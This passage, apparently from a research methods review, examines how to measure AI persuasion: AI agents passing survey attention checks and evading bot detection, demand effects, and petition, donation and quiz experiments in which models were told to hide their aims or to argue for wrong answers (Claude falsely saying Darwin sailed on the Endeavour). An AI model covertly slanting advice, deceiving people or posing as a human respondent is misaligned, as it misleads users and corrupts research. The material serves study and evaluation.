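Recruitment is an obstacle only for persuaders who have to find an audience. An assistant that millions of people already consult doesn't need to buy advertisements, and Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. Their take-up figures are relevant to a campaign or scammer with no existing audience, but are of little use for judging an assistant that slants the advice its users ask for.

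### When the participant is an AI

Researchers who use attention checks assume that a coherent answer comes from a person who is paying attention. Westwood tested this assumption with an automated respondent built on a language model. It took 20 standard attention checks 300 times each and passed 99.8% of the time, with ten errors in 6,000 attempts. To detect models, some researchers use tasks that are easy for a model but that almost no person can do, such as reciting the Constitution. The automated respondent declined 97.7% of those.

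Another of Westwood's results, on demand effects, is more worrying for persuasion tests. A demand effect is a change in answers caused by guessing what the researchers want. Westwood gave the automated respondent an existing experiment on whether people are less willing to support a military strike if the target is a democracy. It guessed the hypothesis in over 84% of trials, and its answers showed an effect 22.2 pp larger than in the original experiment with people. In another experiment, on welfare, the increase was only 3 pp.

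Careless respondents shrink a measured effect, but AI agents that shift more than people do would inflate it. If one respondent in 20 was an agent that moved by 32 pp and the rest were people who moved by 10 pp, the study would report an average of 11.1 pp. The researcher would also have unknowingly recruited a simulated persuadee, whose shift would have no meaning for the target audience. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, observe that an AI agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently without ever having used any. Likewise, an agent can discuss pensions without having any savings at risk.

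To save time, Westwood generated the answers behind his pass rate without running the part of the system that fills in survey pages. The result shows that the questions no longer separate people from models, but it doesn't show that a panel that monitored typing, devices and account histories would miss the agent.

Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026) make much the same point in defence of the panels. In *Reply to Westwood*, they argue that completing one survey from a link is far easier than maintaining an account in a managed panel, where an agent would need a credible history and would have to avoid detection across many studies. One of the five works for Prolific and another has advised it, and *PNAS*, which published Westwood's study, rejected their letter. The distinction is still fair, and Westwood doesn't claim that agents already dominate panels.

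The survey firm Verasight accepted in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that undetected agents could bias results, but argued that solutions exist. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, said that for now the threat was "more hypothetical than empirical". He pointed to identity checks and to a tool, launched in February 2026, that looks for non-human behaviour throughout a study. The tool's reported accuracy of 100% comes from Prolific's internal testing.

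### How common AI answers are

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint funded by Prolific, covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. The researchers detected AI agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or less everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detection tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined to collaborate on the study, objected that outsiders can't verify a tool that Prolific hasn't released.

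Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and included 211 people who took the survey in person, a group most earlier work lacked. They tried 12 detection tests and kept the five that these people rarely failed and ordinary commercial agents often failed. These tests examined typing patterns, abilities most people lack, responses to hidden instructions, and signs of automated browsing.

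| Source of respondents | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These percentages could overstate or understate how many respondents were agents. A person who pastes an answer from elsewhere could also fail, and Prolific's 6% is 12 of 200 respondents, which doesn't differ significantly from the in-person rate. Some agents may have passed. An expert with full knowledge of the tests designed an agent that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1.

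The two studies report different levels, but in both MTurk is by far the worst. Coppock and colleagues' reassuring comparisons between MTurk and national samples predate these agents. Their results are still evidence about how people respond to persuasion, but they don't show that a sample recruited on MTurk today is trustworthy.

People who get help from AI are probably more common than agents that work alone. In a Prolific pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of participants copied text, pasted text or did both on a page with an open question. Many of the answers read like a model's, though copying and pasting does not prove AI use. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy tasks. A persuasive conversation is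 such a task. A participant can paste each of the chatbot's arguments into another model and copy back the reply, meeting any minimum length while barely reading. Their final rating can then look like resistance to persuasion.

Human fraud may be a bigger problem than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman describes people who speak little or no English and pass as members of another country's panel. He argues that apparent bots are often such people. They may answer every question without being able to follow a conversation about pensions.

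### Defences and their costs

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a panel carefully. Westwood recommends asking panels how often they recheck members' identities, how many surveys each member has recently completed, and whether members log in from the place where they registered. For studies that need more certainty, he suggests recruiting from postal addresses or interviewing people face to face.

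Within a study, researchers can block pasting, show instructions as images, ask for spoken answers, or hide text that only software would read. Rilla and colleagues list a weakness for each kind of measure. For example, some models can read images, and recordings raise privacy concerns. Even reminding participants not to use AI can make them suspicious of whoever they are talking to, which could change how they respond to a persuader. Recording keystrokes is less obtrusive, and *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* applied this method to three Prolific studies with 928 participants in 2025.

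Researchers need to check detection tests on real people before using them. Zhang and colleagues discarded some tests that more than 16% of their in-person participants failed, and a researcher who used one of those on a panel would have mistaken ordinary people for agents. Researchers can exclude people who fail a detection test given before random assignment. But whether someone pastes text during the conversation may depend on what the chatbot said, so it is safer to keep people who paste in the main analysis and report how many there were in each group.

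Blocking outside help can also make a persuasion test less realistic. A saver who doubts a chatbot's advice may well ask a second chatbot, or her brother, before moving money. If the target audience can get a second opinion, a study that prevents participants from getting one may overstate how much a persuader would influence that audience.

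## Detecting and bounding demand effects

Even a person who reads every message can report a view they don't hold. Suppose a crowdworker splits the imaginary $1,000 evenly, talks for ten minutes with a chatbot that praises the risky fund, and then puts more into that fund when asked again. The chatbot may have convinced her, or she may be giving the answer she thinks the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. A demand effect doesn't help predict what a saver at home would do, because the saver has no researcher to please.

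### How a persuasion test gives its purpose away

AI persuasion tests give participants unusually clear clues about what the researchers expect to find. Participants who answer the same question before and after a conversation can guess that the researchers are looking for a change, and a chatbot that argues for one side shows them the direction. Crowdworkers also have a reason to give the answers they think researchers want. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) points out that MTurk workers depend on researchers to approve their work and need a high approval rate to qualify for later studies.

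Asking the same question before and after a message may do little harm by itself. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) concluded that researchers could largely dismiss this concern, but it relied on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised respondents. Asking twice can also shrink an effect, since people who have just stated a view may stick to it to seem consistent. Researchers can check by skipping the first question for a random part of the sample, but that group then needs more people for the same precision, nearly three times as many if first and final ratings correlate at 0.8.

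A demand effect is different from a sincere change of mind that fades. If a chatbot convinces a saver to move her pension, and she regrets it a few days after doing so, the chatbot still persuaded her and the money has still moved. Both kinds of change could disappear from a survey a month later, so a shrinking effect isn't evidence that participants were pretending.

### Putting bounds on the effect

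Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, because the conversation itself can create them:

measured effect = true effect + demand in the conversation group − demand in the comparison group

If the conversation group and the comparison group both raise their ratings by 3 points to please the researchers, the difference between them doesn't change. But people in a comparison group often don't know which answer the researchers want. If only the conversation group adds 3 points, a true effect of 7 points is measured as 10 points.

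De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed a way to bound demand effects. Researchers tell some participants in each group that they expect high answers and others that they expect low ones, then measure how far the answers move.

Suppose the average final rating is 60 in the conversation group and 50 in the comparison group, and that hints can raise or lower either average by 2 points. The measured effect is 10 points. Researchers find the lowest plausible effect by comparing conversation participants who received the "low" hint with comparison participants who received the "high" hint, which gives 58 − 52 = 6 points. The reverse comparison gives the highest plausible effect, 62 − 48 = 14 points.

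lower bound = 58 − 52 = 6

upper bound = 62 − 48 = 14

The true effect should then lie between 6 and 14 points, apart from sampling error. This holds only if the deliberate hints are at least as strong as the natural ones, and if participants generally follow hints instead of defying them. De Quidt and colleagues tested for defiance by giving people the same task twice, the second time with a strongly worded hint. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and only 5% moved the opposite way.

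Nobody can test the assumption about strength directly, and it is the harder one to defend when a chatbot argues openly for one side. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, a participant's belief about what the researchers want runs from −1 (certain they want a low answer) to 1 (certain they want a high one). Two clues of strength a and b combine into a belief of (a + b) ÷ (1 + ab).

Suppose that participants who were certain what the researchers wanted would add 6 points to please them, and that the conversation has already raised participants' belief about what is wanted to 0.9, where 1 is certainty. Demand then adds 5.4 points, so the measured average is 60 when the true average is 54.6. A "low" hint of strength −0.5 reduces the belief only to (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.45) = 0.73, and a "high" hint of 0.5 raises it to 0.97, so the average moves only between 59.0 and 60.4. In a comparison group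 that had no idea what the researchers wanted, the same hints move the average from 50 to 47 or 53. The bounds on the effect are therefore 59.0 − 53 = 6.0 and 60.4 − 47 = 13.4, but the true effect is 54.6 − 50 = 4.6, which is below both.

The conversation group in this example barely responds to the hints because it has already guessed what the study is meant to show. A researcher who saw only the small response might conclude that demand was negligible. Asking participants what they think the study's purpose is before giving any hint would help detect the problem.

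De Quidt and colleagues tried their method on 11 standard economic tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or investing in a risky project, with about 19,000 participants. Weak hints stated what the researchers expected, and the choices of people who received "high" and "low" hints differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. Strong hints told people they would "do us a favor" by giving more or less than usual, and the average gap rose to 0.6 standard deviations. Using real instead of imaginary money made little difference, though the stakes were low.

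If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, a weak hint would produce a gap of about 3 points, close to the 4 in the first example, and a strong hint would produce a gap of 15. With the strong hint, averages of 60 and 50 could each move by 7.5 points either way, so the bounds on their difference would run from −5 to 25. The choice of hint therefore determines whether the bounds on a 10-point effect exclude zero. De Quidt and colleagues recommend weak hints for most studies because an explicit statement usually reveals more about the researcher's hypothesis than the design does. That argument is less convincing for a ten-minute sales pitch, so a careful researcher would report both sets of bounds, even though the strong hints probably exaggerate the problem.

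### What happens when participants know the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson looked for demand effects in political surveys and found little sign of them. They repeated five well-known experiments across five surveys, with more than 12,000 respondents from MTurk and the survey firm Qualtrics. Before each experiment, they told some respondents its purpose or hinted at it, and told others nothing. In one experiment, respondents read about a planned white supremacist rally, some in an article that stressed free speech. The others covered partisan news, welfare, job applications and military force against democracies.

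Knowing an experiment's purpose didn't reliably increase any of the treatment effects. In three of the surveys, Mummolo and Peterson also offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, the bonus raised the effect by 14 percentage points in the military force experiment and by about 5 points, with borderline significance, in the welfare experiment. It had no detectable effect in the Qualtrics samples.

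Some respondents may also have guessed the purpose of the study without being told. Those who had identified the hypothesis of one experiment showed an effect about 6 points larger in the next, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They made up about 38% of that sample, so even if demand caused the whole difference, it would inflate the average effect by only 2 to 3 points.

These results are reassuring only if respondents took in what the researchers told them. About a third could pick out the correct hypothesis from a list without help. Telling respondents the hypothesis raised that share by 19 percentage points in one experiment, so many still missed it. If knowing the hypothesis made those extra people inflate the effect by 10 points, the average would rise by only 0.19 × 10 = 1.9 points, which would be hard to detect. A post on a statistics blog, *Hey participants in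 survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), raises this objection, and Mummolo and Peterson also suggest inattention as one reason for their results.

The findings probably don't extend to a live conversation with an AI. To give the answer the researchers want, someone who reads a single version of a news article has to work out what the other versions said and which answer would support the theory, while someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for a policy only has to move the slider towards it. Mummolo and Peterson also note that laboratory participants pick up cues from talking to researchers, and that automated surveys remove this contact. A chatbot asks questions and responds to doubts, even though it isn't the researcher, and some people may find it awkward to tell it they haven't changed their minds.

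Participants may not want to help researchers get the result they expect. Earlier studies cited by Mummolo and Peterson found smaller effects among experienced participants, who should be better at guessing what researchers want. People who notice a sales pitch may also become more resistant to it. Mummolo and Peterson's own surveys make a large demand effect less likely in general, but they can't be used to estimate its size in conversations with an AI.

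### The largest study of AI conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue, explained their view in writing, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. Average support was 9.4 percentage points higher than in a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 15.2 points.

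The comparison group rules out changes that would have happened anyway. In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), comparison participants talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, which also accounts for the effects of spending time with a chatbot, including boredom and fatigue. But this conversation doesn't hint at which political answer the researchers want, so any demand effect in the persuasion group remains in the measured difference between the groups.

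Comparisons between persuaders are less vulnerable to demand effects. Every persuader in the study argued for a set position, so participants should have been about equally able to guess the study's purpose with any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Some other strategies, such as appealing to the participant's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, the strategy should have mattered much less.

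These differences suggest that the arguments caused much of the change, though using more facts might also have made the chatbot's aim more obvious. The differences can't reveal a demand effect that all the persuaders shared. If every measured effect included 3 points of demand, the ranking would be correct but each estimate would be 3 points too high.

Participants talked for an average of seven turns, although two were enough to earn the fee. This makes it less likely that most were rushing, but engaged participants may still have wanted to please the researchers.

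Hackenburg and colleagues also recontacted participants from their first study after a month. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o and came back, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. A similar share lasted five weeks in Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiment. Other researchers have found effects that last for weeks among conspiracy believers.

Asking participants again after a delay makes it less likely that they are answering out of momentary politeness to the chatbot. If an effect of 10 points falls to 4, the 4 points are better evidence of sincere change than the original 10. The 6 points that disappeared could be demand effects, sincere change that faded, or both. The remaining 4 could also include some demand effects, because participants who recognise the study may remember what the researchers seemed to want, or repeat an earlier answer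 to look consistent.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of the effect lasted by comparing the immediate and later effects among the same people, so a change in who answered can't explain the drop. But people who return for a follow-up may hold on to new views better than those who don't, which would make the effect look more lasting than it is. Suppose everyone initially moves by 10 points, and after a month the half who care about the issue keep 8 points while the other half keep none. The average lasting effect is 4 points, but if those who care are twice as likely to return, the follow-up will show (2 × 8 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 points. People keen to please researchers may also be more likely to return, which would leave a larger demand effect in the later result.

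### Telling people who is persuading them

Telling participants that the persuader is an AI does not tell them which answer the researchers expect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure on 1,500 British adults from Prolific, using 60 issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found relatively strong effects. All participants talked to the same persuasive chatbot. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and its orders to hide its aim.

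Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. When participants saw both the label and the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

Spelling out the chatbot's aim halved the change, which is some evidence against simple eagerness to please, since participants who mainly wanted to please the chatbot should not have changed less once they knew its aim. But knowing the chatbot's aim is different from knowing the researchers' aim. Participants who saw the instructions may have resisted sincerely, or they may have guessed that the researchers were testing a warning and expected it to work. The same ambiguity affects *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), in which some participants saw a warning before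 talking to a persuasive model.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group without a persuasive conversation, so the remaining 6.3 points are only a before-and-after change and don't estimate sincere persuasion either.

### Hiding the purpose or separating the final question

A cover story gives participants a different explanation for the study. In one experiment on racial attitudes that Mummolo and Peterson describe, the researcher said the subject was "people and places in the news". A persuasion researcher could say the study is about how clearly chatbots explain things, and put the pension question among several unrelated ones. This may hide the hypothesis, but participants can still see that the chatbot spent ten minutes praising one fund. Using a cover story also means deceiving participants, which Mummolo and Peterson think is often unnecessary in ordinary surveys. De Quidt, Vesterlund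 and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, are also optimistic that good design is normally enough.

Researchers can reduce demand effects further by making the persuasion hard to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants shopped with the help of a chatbot. When it had secret instructions to promote sponsored products, 61.2% chose one, compared with 26.8% when it only listed them first. Most participants seem not to have noticed the persuasion, so a wish to confirm the researchers' hypothesis probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Some may still have taken the chatbot's recommendation to save effort. Choosing a product is also very different from changing a settled political view, so the result doesn't show that political effects are equally free of demand effects.

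Researchers can also ask the final question a few days later, in what looks like an unrelated survey with a different study name. A participant who doesn't connect the two surveys has little reason to please the first set of researchers. To keep the link hidden, the second survey needs other topics and a different design, and its invitation shouldn't mention the earlier study. Researchers also have to explain the connection afterwards. With a delay, effects can again fade and participants can return selectively, so a low score could mean that the original change was insincere or that it didn't last. Asking everyone for another rating at the end of the first session would help distinguish these explanations, but would also make the purpose more obvious. Real donations and petition signatures, as in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), are a further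 check on stated opinions.

### Measuring demand in AI conversations directly

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured demand effects directly in persuasive conversations with an AI, although one may exist in such a fast-growing literature. A persuasion study could add the bounding method without recruiting extra participants for each version, because De Quidt and colleagues got similar results whether they gave hints to separate groups or asked the same people again at the end with a hint.

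After the usual final rating, the researchers could ask participants what they think the study is meant to show. The researchers could then tell a random half of each group that they expect higher ratings and the other half that they expect lower ones, and ask everyone for the rating again. Each bound would use half the sample, so its standard error would be about 40% larger than the original effect's. If nearly everyone in the conversation group had already guessed the purpose, the researchers would need to state their expectations more strongly before they could trust the bounds.

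## Measuring actions and stakes as well as stated opinions

A crowdworker who wants to please the researchers can add 10 points to a slider rating without giving anything up. If she has to give up 20p of her pay to look persuaded, she will do it only if pleasing them is worth 20p to her, and very few people would give up £20 out of politeness. A behavioural outcome, meaning a measured action such as a donation or a signature, therefore limits demand effects in a way that a rating can't, but only weakly if the action requires little sacrifice.

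Actions also avoid the ambiguity of a rise in an average rating, because a regulator can count the people who moved their money.

Measuring actions closes only part of the gap between proxy and target. A crowdworker who gives away part of a real bonus is still a paid participant, and her donation shows only that the chatbot could persuade her to give up a few pence. It doesn't show whether the same chatbot could persuade a saver to move a retirement fund, and almost all the evidence so far involves small sums.

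### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments on Prolific, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, from organisations such as the Woodland Trust and the Electoral Reform Society. Most participants then talked for two to ten turns to a model instructed to get their signature without revealing that aim. About a fifth instead talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

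After the conversation, participants said whether they wished to sign. Those who said yes could open the petition form, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and submit the form. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, which excluded anyone who said yes to be agreeable and then closed the form. The details went to the petition site and the researchers didn't store them, so a false name would presumably have counted. Signing took about a minute and meant giving up a little privacy and receiving some unwanted emails.

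The first experiment, in September 2025, measured three other actions. Participants could donate part of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They could click a button up to 100 times, and each click raised 3p for the organisation. Finally, they could leave the money raised with that organisation or switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In the second experiment, in March 2026, participants decided where to send 25p of the researchers' money.

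| Action | Experiment | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | First | +12.8 pp |
| Signed the petition | Second | +19.7 pp |
| Kept the money with the organisation instead of switching it | First | +11.3 pp |
| Sent the 25p to the organisation | Second | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated | First | +4.9 pp (about 8p) |
| Clicks, out of 100 | First | +2.3 (about 7p) |

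The large effects are on actions that required almost no money or effort from participants, such as signing a form or redirecting money that was going to a good cause anyway. Where people had to give up their own money or effort, the models added 7p or 8p each. The units differ too much for a strict comparison, and the effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. But the pattern is a reason not to treat the 19.7 points as a general measure of how easily a chatbot can get people to act.

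The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points is also hard to interpret, because the second experiment used some newer models, new persuasion strategies and two different petitions, and any of these could have contributed.

### Whether a change of opinion predicts an action

Most persuasion studies measure only opinions, so it matters whether the persuader that changes opinions most also gets the most people to act. The petition researchers could check this because they measured support for each petition as well as signatures. Their first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, each combining one of five models with one of three kinds of instructions. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

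With so few conditions, these correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation, which treats the conditions as independent, gives a 95% interval of about −0.48 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The experiments could therefore have missed a fairly strong relationship, especially since the effects on signing differed little between strategies and some of that difference was due to chance. The correlations are also across conditions, not individuals, so they don't show that a person's opinion of a petition is unrelated to whether she signs it.

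The results for telling models to supply facts about the issue are more convincing. This strategy was among the best at raising support for a petition, as in earlier studies of political opinion. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model draw on every strategy raised it by 23.7.

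A developer who used opinion ratings to identify the most dangerous strategy would therefore have picked the one that produced the fewest signatures. Opinion ratings correctly indicated the direction of the effect, since the conversations raised both support and signing on average, but they were a poor guide to how the strategies ranked by signatures.

An exploratory analysis suggests a reason. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. A chatbot can apparently get people to act on a view they already hold without changing that view. In the pension case, a test of beliefs could therefore miss savers who already find the risky fund appealing and need only a nudge to move their money.

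### Donations and professional fundraisers

A donation costs more than a signature, and it lets researchers compare AI with professional fundraisers. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age. AI models raised agreement by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did. They beat ordinary crowdworkers by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. An AI restricted to messages as short and slow as the debaters' tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

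The persuaders were experts, but their audience was Prolific crowdworkers. The results are therefore strong evidence about which persuader does better with crowdworkers, but they provide none about audiences that are harder to persuade.

In the fourth experiment, each persuadee received a £1 bonus from the researchers and could donate any part of it to Save the Children and keep the rest. Before deciding, they talked by text to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK, or to an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of ten minutes. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in the petition study. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

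Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2p and the canvassers raised it by 6.4p. The claim that AI was "nearly 3x" as effective is based on this comparison. In a revised version of the paper, the figures are 21.3p and 6.6p, a ratio of just over three. On the original figures, Claude brought in 10.8p more per person than the canvassers, or about £108 more over a thousand conversations. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

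The ratio is much less certain than the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8p, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero can produce almost any ratio. The interval for the gap between Claude and the canvassers was 6.4p to 15.1p, so there is little doubt that Claude did better. The ratio also compares increases, not total donations. If people gave 30p on average after a neutral chat (an invented figure, since the main text doesn't report the real one), they would have given 47.2p after talking to Claude and 36.4p after talking to a canvasser, which makes the Claude total only 1.3 times as large.

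The canvassers' task also differed greatly from their usual work. AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. In the experiment they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text, and could raise no more than £1 from anyone. A canvasser who could have persuaded someone to give £10 a month therefore got the same credit as one who persuaded them to give £1. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23 and brought in 6.4p. The result stands for £1 donations by text, but it is weak evidence about who would raise more money for the charity.

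In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back, a median of 4.5 months after the donation study, and gave them a new £1 to divide. They detected no effect of the original conversation on this second decision, though they hadn't preregistered the follow-up. If the effect fades, that may not matter for a one-off transfer, since the money has already been given. It matters more for an action people must keep repeating, such as a monthly payment they can cancel.

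On this evidence, AI models outperform canvassers with this audience, whether measured by opinions or donations. That looks more reassuring about opinion ratings than the petition study does. But the AI used a different strategy for each measure, so the results don't show that the same persuader would have won on both.

### Paying people to resist bad advice

Many participants would be glad to have signed a petition or given to a children's charity, but a scammer asks for something the victim would refuse if she understood it. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, came closer to that situation by giving persuadees a financial reason to resist.

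Researchers recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific, some as persuaders and the rest to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks' time. To steer one participant away from the right answer, Claude claimed that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, not the *Beagle*.

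People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. A 2026 revision of the paper added a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3.

| Persuader | Change in accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Change in accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | +7.8 pp | −7.8 pp |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 pp | −15.1 pp |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 pp | −17.5 pp |

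Claude beat the human persuaders whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, but its advantage in getting people to choose the right answer was no longer significant once the researchers excluded very easy questions. DeepSeek beat them only when arguing for the wrong answer.

The table's apparent ranking of DeepSeek above Claude at misleading people depends on what the researchers asked about. The two models took part in separate experiments, and the second replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. On the kinds of question that both experiments included, people accepted 40.0% of Claude's wrong answers and 34.7% of DeepSeek's, a difference just short of significance.

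Truthful persuaders had less room to change answers than deceptive ones, so Claude's larger effect when deceiving people does not show that lies worked better than the truth. People started with 70.2% of answers right, which left a truthful persuader only the other 29.8% to improve. Claude's 12.2-point gain when truthful is equivalent to correcting about 41% of those errors, while its 15.1-point reduction when deceptive is equivalent to spoiling about 22% of the answers people would have got right. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting accuracy may explain part of the asymmetry. Timing may have had the opposite effect, because people with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while people alone could move on after 20 seconds. If the extra time improved answers, the figures overstate how much the truthful arguments helped and understate how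 much the deceptive ones hurt.

Describing the quiz takers as "paid for correct answers" overstates their financial incentive. Everyone received £5, and the 50 most accurate of the roughly 700 quiz takers with a persuader won another £10, so the bonus averaged about 70p per person. Because only the top scorers won it, someone who thought she had already missed several questions had little reason to check the next claim carefully.

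Even so, people learned to resist. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. As the quiz went on, people accepted Claude's wrong answers less often but its right answers about as often as before. People who had already rejected one of its false claims were particularly likely to reject later ones. A quiz on checkable facts gives people several chances to notice within half an hour that a persuader is misleading them, whereas someone who takes bad pension advice may not get a first chance for ten years.

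### Whether small stakes make compliance cheap

A sceptic can object that participants in these studies give up nothing they would miss. A bonus feels like found money, the sums are tiny, and the research team's involvement implies that someone reputable has checked the charity or the chatbot. If so, the studies may show little more than how agreeable people are when they have little to lose.

Random assignment addresses part of this problem. People in the donation study's comparison group had the same £1, the same charity and the same researchers behind it, so a general willingness to give away found money should raise donations in every group and cancel out. But persuasion may still work better when little money is at stake. Suppose 30% of people would give away £1 without persuasion, and 1% would give away £1,000. A persuader who doubled the odds of saying yes at any stake would add 16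 percentage points in the first case but only 1 point in the second. A larger stake might well reduce the odds ratio too.

The petition researchers tested whether the sum at stake mattered by randomly setting the bonus at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. The persuasive conversation raised donations by 8p overall and by 12p among people with the two larger bonuses. If the four amounts were about equally common, the increase for the two smaller bonuses must have been about 4p. The two larger bonuses were on average four times the size of the two smaller ones, and the increase in donations was about three times as large. So the increase grew with the bonus, but probably fell slightly as a share of it. These results can't be extrapolated to much larger sums, such as a pension.

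The option to switch money to GiveWell addresses a different part of the objection. The conversation made people 11.3 points more likely to stay with the petition's sponsor, and merely feeling generous after a pleasant chat would have given them no reason to prefer that sponsor to another good cause. They may still have wanted to please the researchers, since the chatbot had made it obvious which organisation to choose. As de Quidt and colleagues found in economic tasks, small real-money stakes do little by themselves to stop participants from following hints.

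The quiz results are the strongest reply. Participants had no generous or self-interested reason to accept a wrong answer, and the instructions had warned them that the advice might be unhelpful. They still followed deceptive advice often enough to reduce their accuracy by 15.1 points. But few people care about trivia such as which ship Darwin sailed on. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that changing a quiz answer has few social consequences, so people are easier to persuade than on a question tied to their identity or relationships.

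The researchers' implied endorsement is harder to dismiss, because random assignment can't remove it. A stranger who wants a saver's money has to overcome her suspicion that he is a thief. A participant on a research platform has little reason for that suspicion, so the studies leave out what may be the most difficult part of the persuader's job. This objection is weaker for an assistant in a bank's own app, since the bank's name provides a similar endorsement in real life.

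However, low stakes don't always make people easier to persuade. Someone with £1 at risk may not bother to follow a complicated argument, while a worried saver may cling to confident advice because so much depends on the decision. A real persuader may also have months instead of ten minutes. The usual assumption that effects on small bonuses are an upper limit on real-world effects is therefore less safe than it looks. The three studies support the conclusion that conversations with AI can get paid participants to take small actions and accept small losses, but they don't provide a reliable way to estimate how large the effects would be when more is at stake.

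### Raising the stakes without harming anyone

Researchers can make a decision matter more to participants without putting their savings at risk. One design would give each participant a sum of money and let them keep it or invest it in an invented fund that loses half its value on average. A fact sheet would accurately state the fund's fees and past losses. A random half of the participants would then talk to a model that argues for the fund, and the other half would talk to a model about something neutral for the same length of time. The outcome would be the share of each group that invests.

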